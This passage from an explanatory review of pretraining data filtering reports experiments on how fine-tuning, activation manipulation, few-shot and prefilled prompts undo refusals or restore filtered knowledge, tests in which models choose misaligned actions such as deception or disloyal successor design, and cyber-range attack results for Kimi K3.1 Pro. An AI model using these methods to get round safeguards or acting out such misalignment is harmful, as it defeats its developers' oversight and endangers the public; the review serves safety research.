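Even a model that knows little about a dangerous subject should decline questions about it, since a confident wrong answer can also do harm. Filtering might make this harder to teach, because the model has hardly seen the subject it needs to recognise.

Rathi and Radford trained each of their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer other requests normally, then tested it on new examples. The model trained with token replacement refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with masked tokens refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

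Their explanation is that a filtered model can learn to refuse medical questions without understanding medicine, because it only has to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easy to learn. In a further test that supports this, filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but might struggle to make it answer questions about neurology while refusing those about infectious disease.

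### Teaching the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the filtered-out biology knowledge by adversarially fine-tuning the models on the scientific papers in the WMDP collection. After two passes through the papers, totaling 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still performed well below the unfiltered model. In earlier studies, a few hundred steps or fewer were usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

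One such safeguard is circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. The team compared it with filtering by training both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biology scores. Circuit breaking had apparently hidden knowledge that was still in the model, whereas the filtered models had much less to recover.

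The filtered models were less robust in another test, in which the researchers directly manipulated the models' internal activity. This raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but was less successful on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the manipulation made the models better at exploiting the format of the multiple-choice questions.

They also tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and added the rewritten papers to the midtraining data. This seemed to slow relearning slightly on the multiple-choice test, but elsewhere it gave no benefit and often raised the models' scores. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

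Other experiments make filtering look much less durable. Rathi and Radford compared it with RMU, a method that tries to make a finished model unlearn a subject. They counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model. Token filtering with replacement was much more durable, requiring 13 times as many as RMU.

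In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a document-filtered model of about 1 billion parameters caught up with the unfiltered one after 100,000 tokens of medical text, which is less text than twenty research papers of the length found in the WMDP collection. The token-filtered model took 230,000 tokens.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method adds active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the algorithm takes one step in the opposite direction on the removed medical documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the advantage over filtering grew with model size. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that this is still a small amount, about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

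Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' was still behind after 300 million. The models differed in size and subject, but a more important reason is probably that the researchers measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their model predicted medical papers. Much of what makes these papers predictable is their style and common vocabulary, which a model may pick up from a handful of examples. To answer a question about the result of a particular experiment, a model usually needs to have learned that result. The 100,000-token figure may therefore understate the training needed to restore useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues came closer to measuring such knowledge, but only through exam questions.

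Even a perfect filter does not guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn the removed subject. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this argument mathematically. If a developer removes every document in a harmful dataset, and the remaining data are independent of it, the trained weights contain no information about those documents. But the speed of later learning also depends on how the weights are arranged. The paper describes a way to rescale some weights that changes how fast the model learns without changing its outputs. A developer who wants to claim that a model resists retraining therefore has to test this directly.

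### Is computing power or data the obstacle?

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more, at very little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs would cost about $50, and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Their estimate may be too low, because the run they priced did not bring the filtered models level with the unfiltered one. But even if full recovery cost ten times as much, many individuals could afford it.

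In reply, O'Brien and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to teaching a model the missing knowledge may be getting good training material. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though their subject is deliberately harmless, and a collection on actual weapons would require rarer expertise. As a precaution, the team did not release the documents that its filter had removed.

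The argument is partly convincing, because a person who needs an AI system's help to build a weapon is unlikely to know which papers to teach it. It is weaker if a small or carelessly chosen set of documents would be enough. The papers in the WMDP collection came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so the expense came from selecting them and writing questions about them, and an attacker may not need to do either as carefully. O'Brien and colleagues say it is not well understood how much the success of training on such a dataset depends on the effort put into it.

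The cost of assembling dangerous data protects a model only until one group has paid it. That group could then share the data, or a model already trained on it, and later groups would avoid the expense.

For protein models, getting the data is hardly an obstacle, since the sequences come from public databases. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed and recovered almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case, a 3-billion-parameter model, cost $47 to $79 in computing time. The cost rose with model size, but they conclude that filtering is not durable against someone with modest resources and access to the relevant data.

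### Can a capable model work out what is missing?

A more capable model might work out dangerous knowledge without the removed documents. People developed that knowledge through reasoning and experiment, and a model that has learned enough chemistry and biology may be able to repeat some of the reasoning. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from pieces of information in their training data. They consider it an open question when a model could learn a dangerous ability from harmless text in this way, and how that would change with scale.

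The mathematical argument about perfect filtering also allows for the possibility that a model could gain knowledge useful for the harmful task from safe documents, even if its weights contain no information about a set of harmful ones.

Experiments so far have found little sign that models recover filtered knowledge from the material that remains. Almost a third of the midtraining data used by O'Brien and colleagues was academic papers and encyclopaedia articles, but their filtered models still did no better than guessing on the cloze test. This is weak evidence about today's best models, because the models tested were small and answered without first working through the problem. The questions also test memory more than reasoning. A model may be able to deduce a workable method from general principles even if it cannot deduce which mutations appeared in a particular experiment.

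Rathi and Radford argue that a filtered model would have to reason at length about the missing subject, and that this written reasoning would give monitoring software more to detect than a short answer from memory. This helps only while the developer runs the model, and only if the model cannot look the material up.

The developer could also filter more broadly, so that the model has less to reason from. This would remove chemistry and biology that are useful to legitimate users, as Anthropic's stricter thresholds began to do. Whether that is acceptable depends on the users, since a school may not need advanced virology but a vaccine laboratory would.

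One way around this is to release a filtered model to the public and give approved researchers a complete one. Rathi and Radford think a developer could make the complete version by training the filtered model on the missing material. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. That is plausible only if the developer has a large advantage over the attacker in data or computing power, since both would train the model in much the same way.

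### From small models to frontier models

O'Brien and colleagues trained the largest models of any stated size in these experiments, with 6.9 billion parameters, but did not aim to compete even with other models of that size. Their unfiltered model scored 43% on the biology questions without shortcuts, compared with 65% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Developers have begun to filter the training data of much more capable models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but to measure the effect with the same confidence, they would also have to train a matching model on unfiltered data.

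Filtering has tended to have stronger effects in larger models, which is encouraging, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models learn from the small amount of dangerous material that a filter misses. Experiments on small models cannot settle this, because the reversal might begin only in models larger than those tested.

Filtering may also work better for some subjects than others. Medicine is a large field with a distinctive vocabulary, while the knowledge needed to make a virus more dangerous is a small part of virology and overlaps with vaccine research. A small subject may be easier to remove because fewer documents cover it, or harder because each missed document matters more. Casper and colleagues doubt whether filtering can separate closely connected abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

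Multiple-choice questions also cover only part of what a weapon maker would need. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that help with a biological weapon may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools. A model that scores low lacks certain facts, but it might still help someone plan experiments or find mistakes in a procedure.

Averages can also hide large differences within a subject. In the largest protein model of Maiwald and colleagues, filtering lowered the average score for predicting mutations in viral proteins by 0.124. More than half of the total loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The loss was only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. One likely reason is that filtering tends to have the greatest effect where the unfiltered model was good to begin with. A developer who looked only at the average could believe that the filter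 had worked for virus families where it had barely lowered the score.

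## Does filtering also remove bad behaviour?

A tendency is harder to filter out than a fact, because it does not depend on a few specialised documents. Developers were removing offensive language from training data years before they tried to remove virology, hoping that a model trained on polite text would be polite. But a model can express contempt for a group of people in words found in any newspaper. Compliance with harmful requests is even harder to trace to particular documents, because developers want the model to do what users ask in almost every other case.

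Filtering may also remove the examples a model needs to recognise bad behaviour. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying it and at answering questions in most subject areas. They wondered whether developers should instead add toxic text to the training data.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

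Li and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4, the web collection whose word filter Dodge and colleagues criticised. They added posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abusive discussion. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models on each mixture.

Their reasoning concerns how a model represents concepts internally. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of a concept *i* as its entanglement:

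entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept *j*

Each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 when the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 when it lies along the same line as another. In a toy network with 4 dimensions and 12 features, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is rare in a model's training data, its direction may therefore overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing it would damage them too.

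Results from the larger models gave some support to this idea. Simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 25% 4chan data than from that of the model trained on C4 alone. The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The table shows the average toxicity of the models' output, on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts from the Toxigen test.

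| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data started out more toxic but was less toxic after every correction. With steering, the benefit of adding 4chan data began to shrink once it made up more than 10% of the training data.

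The advantage is less general than it appears in the table, because strong steering also reduced the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than the C4 model's. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the C4 model, which left the two about equally good at prediction. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

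The method also depends on someone applying the steering. A company that runs its own model can ensure this, but people who download an open-weight model can leave the steering out, and their model would then be more toxic than if the developer had never added 4chan data.

### Rewriting the bad examples

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also doubted that removing unsafe text was enough, but in *Safety Pretraining* they rewrote it instead of adding it unchanged. They rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained a series of 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections and rewritings. After conversation and refusal training, every model refused nearly all direct harmful requests.

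The differences appeared when the team trained the models further on school mathematics problems. Such training contains nothing harmful but tends to weaken refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
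| The same, plus refusals based on pages rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | 8.4% |

The rewritten pages keep the subject but add context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. For the worst pages, the team wrote dialogues in which an assistant declines a related request and explains why, then turned these dialogues into educational articles.

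The team scattered the warning tag, a special marker, through unsafe passages so that the model learned to associate it with harmful content. When the finished model answers, the software compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning was much less effective, with a compliance rate of about 30% after the mathematics training.

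Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues say this is because the model lacked exposure to unsafe patterns and so could not learn how to respond to them. The five-point difference could also be partly chance, since two models trained on the same data can differ somewhat. The improvements further down the table are larger, but they do not show that exposure to harmful text helps by itself. Most of the added documents also taught the model to refuse or explained why it should, which is close to what the test measures.

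### Testing the difference between facts and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues had to reconcile these findings with their own success in filtering biology data. They hypothesised that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, which would explain both results. To test this, they took two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and tried to make both comply with harmful requests.

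The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful examples, whereas the filtering of biology knowledge had withstood much longer training. The filtered model was also substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, which include several examples of compliance before the request. Circuit breaking was effective here, although it had failed to keep biology knowledge suppressed after a little ordinary fine-tuning.

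These results fit the hypothesis, but the test was small. O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that findings from 1.7-billion-parameter models apply to the most advanced ones. Their biology models were also four times as large and had a different filter, so the experiments differed in more than the type of target. A stricter test would filter the same training data for a subject in one model and for a behaviour in another, then attack both in the same way.

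A model also does not always need to know about something bad in order to refuse it. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one, apparently because medical language was unfamiliar to it. That would not help a model refuse a request for a threatening letter to a neighbour, which contains no unfamiliar language.

### What models learn from text about AI

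One kind of bad behaviour may come from text about a subject that a filter can find, which is AI itself. Web text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model trained on this text and then told that it is an AI assistant might behave like the systems described there. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

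They tested the idea with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline used unfiltered data. For the second model, a blocklist removed about 9% of pretraining documents, including most discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. The other two models used unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described AI systems behaving well under pressure.

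The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. The researchers generated synthetic documents only for the scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources, and held back the textbook questions to see whether any effect would carry over to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

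| Training data | Article questions | Held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering changed a propensity here, which the simple form of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis does not predict. This may be because the model's choices depend partly on what it has learned about how AI systems behave. That is closer to knowledge than a habit of rudeness is, and it comes from text that a filter can recognise.

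Adding good examples had a much larger effect than filtering. Tice and colleagues note that the added documents often show an AI system considering a harmful action and deciding against it. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AI systems in such situations. On a separate personality test, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one for traits such as psychopathy. The researchers suspect that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random.

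The held-out result is encouraging, because the model had not trained on documents about those scenarios. But one AI model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on related themes. The researchers also put kind and reliable AI characters into public-domain novels, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has an AI companion. These stories helped far less than documents written around the test scenarios. The benefit may therefore be limited to situations similar to those the developer thought to describe.

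#### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then trained all four models on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, with safety examples in both sets. When given a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

The gap might be smaller after a commercial developer's post-training. The safety examples in this experiment dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content, while the questions were about deception, power and self-preservation. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch is why the model with good examples made slightly more misaligned choices after post-training.

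The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one after the same post-training. This resembles the 4chan result, in which early exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier to correct later. However, the good examples gave a better result both before and after post-training, so adding bad ones is hard to justify for this purpose.

Good examples also worked when the researchers added them late. After post-training, a model that received them only in an extra stage covering the last 1% of training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that received them throughout (both apparently without the standing instruction). A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

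Other abilities declined somewhat. The average score on seven general tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were present throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. The model with good examples throughout scored 11 points lower than the unfiltered one on two of the tests, one of school science and one of everyday physical reasoning.

#### The limits of two-option questions

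A model that chose at random would take the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% could reflect little preference between the two answers rather than a consistent tendency to deceive. The 9% is much harder to attribute to guessing, especially because Tice and colleagues varied the wording and order of the options.

But a low score shows only that the model picks the better action when shown both options. In practice, an assistant has to notice for itself that it faces a choice, often in the middle of a long task, and then act on it. A model trained on millions of documents about well-behaved AI may have learned to recognise which option such an AI would choose without becoming more likely to think of that option unprompted. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic tests would involve long tasks and tool use, which their models could not handle.

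Training a model on narrowly harmful data can make it misbehave much more widely. The researchers also tested whether training on good examples beforehand protects against this, and found that it did not.

### Unsafe images from safe training data

Image generators allow a more direct test of filtering, because a basic generator has no refusal training and draws whatever it can. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images. They started with 7.94 million images made by other AI generators. A classifier marked 1.2% of these as unsafe. The researchers removed the unsafe images for one model and duplicated them to reach higher shares for others.

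They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 were adversarial, meaning likely to produce violence, nudity or other unsafe content. They evaluated the results with the same classifier.

| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
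| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

With ordinary prompts, the models produced almost no unsafe images, regardless of their training data. Filtering reduced the unsafe images people could get by asking for them, so in this case it acted more like removing an ability than removing a tendency. The overall percentages of unsafe images are far higher than they would be in normal use, because nine in ten prompts were adversarial.

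The effect depended on the proportion of unsafe images rather than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A filter that removes a given share of unsafe images should therefore remain about as useful as a collection grows. The effect of data poisoning, by contrast, seems to depend on the number of bad documents. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

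#### Why 16.6% remained

Even a generator trained with no known unsafe images produced them for almost one adversarial prompt in five. Friedrich and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **The filter had missed some unsafe images.** They rebuilt the collection using only images that four different classifiers all considered safe. Unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%.
- **AI-generated training images had caused the problem.** They trained a model on filtered photographs and other real images from the web instead, and the rate rose to 23.1%.
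- **The unsafe ideas came from the text encoder.** This is the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator, and it has its own training data. Replacing it with one designed for safety reduced the rate to 9.6%, but removing the direction that represented unsafe content in the original encoder did not help.

A generator can still combine harmless elements after filtering. A model that can draw a knife, a frightened face and a red liquid may be able to draw a stabbing, even if its training data included no pictures of one.

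The share of unsafe training data most strongly affected nudity and sexual images, but had no clear relationship with hate or self-harm. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific visual knowledge to draw a naked body, but that whether a scene is humiliating depends on its context. This resembles the distinction between knowledge and propensity, although the evidence comes from a different kind of model.

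Part of the benefit also disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the generators on attractive images that all four classifiers had labelled safe. The rate for the fully filtered model rose by 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, the largest increase among the models trained on about 8 million images. It was still the safest of these models, but the gap between it and the model trained on the most unsafe images shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. One possible reason is that fine-tuning made the generators more capable and their pictures more realistic, so the classifiers recognised more of them as unsafe.

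### Harmful lessons from harmless-looking data

Language models can also combine harmless material into something harmful. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with small models trained on an invented world of drugs and their effects. In this world, saying that a drug causes heart failure is acceptable, because patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug for someone who wants to cause heart failure is harmful. The researchers filtered out every statement that went from a harmful effect to its cause, but the models could still learn the connection from statements that went from cause to effect.

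All the models refused direct harmful requests. But when the researchers wrote the start of the reply, the filtered model gave the harmful answer 30.6% of the time, rising to 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting the harmful statements with a warning was less effective, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. A stricter filter that removed all mention of harmful effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from about 73% to 54%.

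The experiment uses an artificial world and a very easy inference that only reverses a known fact, so it provides little evidence about whether a model could work out a weapon design. The problem is still realistic. A health assistant trained on which drugs are dangerous together has most of the information needed to answer a poisoner's questions, and a developer cannot filter out that information without making the assistant less safe for patients.

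As an alternative, the researchers inserted a short safety judgement after every passage of training text, so that the model learned to check its own writing as it went. In the invented world, this reduced the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% without loss of accuracy. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way on real web text also resisted attacks better than the model Maini and colleagues had released.

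#### Finding the examples responsible

Harmless-looking data can weaken a model's refusals in post-training too, as the mathematics problems did. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) looked for the examples responsible by their effect on the model instead of their content. The researchers estimated each training example's gradient, the direction in which learning from it would change the model's weights. From a public collection of 939,343 examples, they removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of openly unsafe answers.

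Training on the examples that remained after filtering reduced the success of one type of automated attack by up to 22%. This worked better than removing the examples a language model judged unsafe. The removed examples included arithmetic word problems, simple coding tasks and records of software tools failing, which a person checking the data for harmful content would have had no reason to object to.

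The method can also connect training data to behaviour on a different subject. Earlier research found that training a model on insecure code could make it give malicious advice about other matters. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of the resulting harmful answers. In one family of models, a randomly chosen insecure example was closer to the harmful answers than a secure one 86.5% of the time. In another, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

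Ideally, developers would know which behaviour a dataset will produce before they train on it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to predict this for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. On a balanced set of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as guessing. A system that combined an AI auditor's reading of the data with statistics from earlier training runs reached 69.7%. Removing the examples this system helped to identify usually improved models' scores on multiple-choice questions but had little clear benefit in open conversation.

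### When to step in

A developer who adds rewritten text and refusals to pretraining also has to decide when to introduce them. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tests the timing with the same materials and model size as Maini and colleagues. Three models trained on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20% and 60% of pretraining respectively, and then on a mixture that included the rewritten material. A fourth trained on safe text alone throughout.

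With ordinary text generation, the models that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest at the end of pretraining, and the one that never switched was the least safe. After further training on mathematics, switching at about 20% gave the best result. But when the software used warning tags to choose between continuations, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tags meant.

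The researchers suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language and the world. The models that switched earlier also saw more of the rewritten material, but seeing more of it did not consistently make a model safer, so the amount alone cannot explain the results.

The best time to teach good behaviour may therefore differ from the best time to remove knowledge. Rathi and Radford's medical filter lost much of its effect when it started late. Examples of good behaviour can come later, as Tice and colleagues also found, because they don't depend on keeping anything from the model.

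## What have developers filtered from the models they released?

Researchers who study filtering can train a model with and without the filtered material and publish the difference, but companies rarely do this for the models they release. One exception is Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed material on cyberattacks from part of the model's training and published a test score for a version trained with that material.

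### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has about 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the models whose training data O'Brien and colleagues filtered to remove biology.

Moonshot noticed that its Kimi model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced this to security-related text in the general midtraining data and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking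 ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

These cuts applied only to training done after pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which the company had released in July, with much more computing power spent on post-training. K3.1 Pro therefore inherited whatever K3 had learned about security from its pretraining data. It is unclear whether the new midtraining began from the finished K3 or from an earlier copy.

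Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the target run any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). The table combines Moonshot's scores, reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), with two scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

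| Test | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro without the cuts | K3.1 Pro as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's exploit test | 33.3% | 90.5% | 81.0% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | 58% | No score | 95% |
| Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index | 41% | No score | 64% |

### What the comparison can show

Only the two versions of K3.1 Pro make a fair comparison, because K3 also had far less post-training. They differ by 9.5 percentage points, an estimate of what a developer gains by leaving security material out of the later stages of training when the base model was already trained on the open web.

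Filtering from the start of training might work better, since Rathi and Radford's medical filter lost most of its effect when it started late. Moonshot's comparison is therefore a poor guide to how well filtering K3's pretraining data would work.

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 points. That doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it was only a sixth of the 57.2 points that the version without the cuts had gained over K3. Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts, which tends to shrink the differences between strong models' scores. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%.

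The test may also have been very small, with 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. Constantin gives a fourth score, 85.7% for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, and all four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19). If there were 21 tasks, the model would have solved two fewer after the cuts, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Removing security training plausibly weakens a model at security work, but this test alone is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

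### An independent test of the released model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3.1 Pro on three cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks built for practising attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a model that Anthropic released in June under tight restrictions. AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test and ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplies it. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

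| Range | Starting point | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small network with basic protections | 3 of 10 attempts completed | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside, with one vulnerable website exposed | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, but reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened network with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The model did not refuse any of the tasks, so AISI had no safeguards to get around. Moonshot's filtering was meant to reduce the model's abilities, not to teach it to refuse.

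The results do not mean that K3.1 Pro could break into a well-defended company. Martin (2026) notes in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that the networks had no active human defenders. The designers had also planted a route through both Doing Life networks. There were so few attempts that AISI could not rule out modest differences between the models.

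### How the cuts could work and leave so much ability

Moonshot compared the model with what it would otherwise have been, while AISI compared it with another company's model. Both results can be right, because a model that would have been extremely good at attacking networks can lose some of that ability and still be very good at it.

General training probably accounts for much of what remained. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, run programs, interpret errors and try again after a failure. It does the same things when it repairs software. K3.1 Pro's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of ordinary coding work at the command line, rose from 13% to 67%, according to Franzen. Moonshot had deliberately kept the training that produces these skills. Casper and colleagues' doubt about separating closely connected abilities applies here, because removing all the practice that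 helps a model exploit flaws would also have made it worse at programming.

Some of the remaining ability may have come from security material in K3's pretraining data or from material that Moonshot's filter missed. Outsiders cannot tell how much each source contributed without scores for the filter.

The two organisations also tested different skills: Moonshot tested writing exploits for particular flaws, while AISI tested moving through a network over many steps. Faisal notes that AISI's test did not cover exploit development. Even a severe loss of ability on Moonshot's test might therefore have had only a modest effect on AISI's. AISI had no access to a version without the cuts, so its results cannot show whether the cuts affected performance on the ranges.

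Moonshot arguably kept to its stated aim. It said the released model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and two newer OpenAI models have completed Zero Energy. But the limit is generous because it rises whenever a closed model improves. It also covers only ability, not whether the developer can still monitor and block requests, as Anthropic can with Mythos 5. AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level.

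### Did K3 inherit another company's restrictions?

A model's training data can also lack dangerous material because its source had withheld it. Some commentators suspect that this happened to K3.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 in July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of them, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20. On a simulated network with a 32-step attack path, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

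The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, as one explanation for the gap. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about hacking, so answers collected from its models would include plenty of ordinary programming but few working exploits. If Moonshot trained K3 on such answers, the classifiers would in effect have filtered K3's training data, and K3 could have learned to program without learning the most advanced attacks.

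This hypothesis rests on an allegation, and simpler explanations also fit the gap in scores. K3 scored 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which suggests that it was weak at long practical tasks in general, including those that Anthropic's classifiers would have had no reason to block. K3.1 Pro then improved at both kinds of task after more reinforcement learning. A proper test would require training similar models on another model's outputs, with and without the blocked material.

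K3 was still capable for an open-weight model. It completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rates it as much more reliable on long cyber tasks than the open-weight models the company had tested earlier. If Anthropic's restrictions did carry over, K3 remained quite capable despite them.

### What other developers disclose

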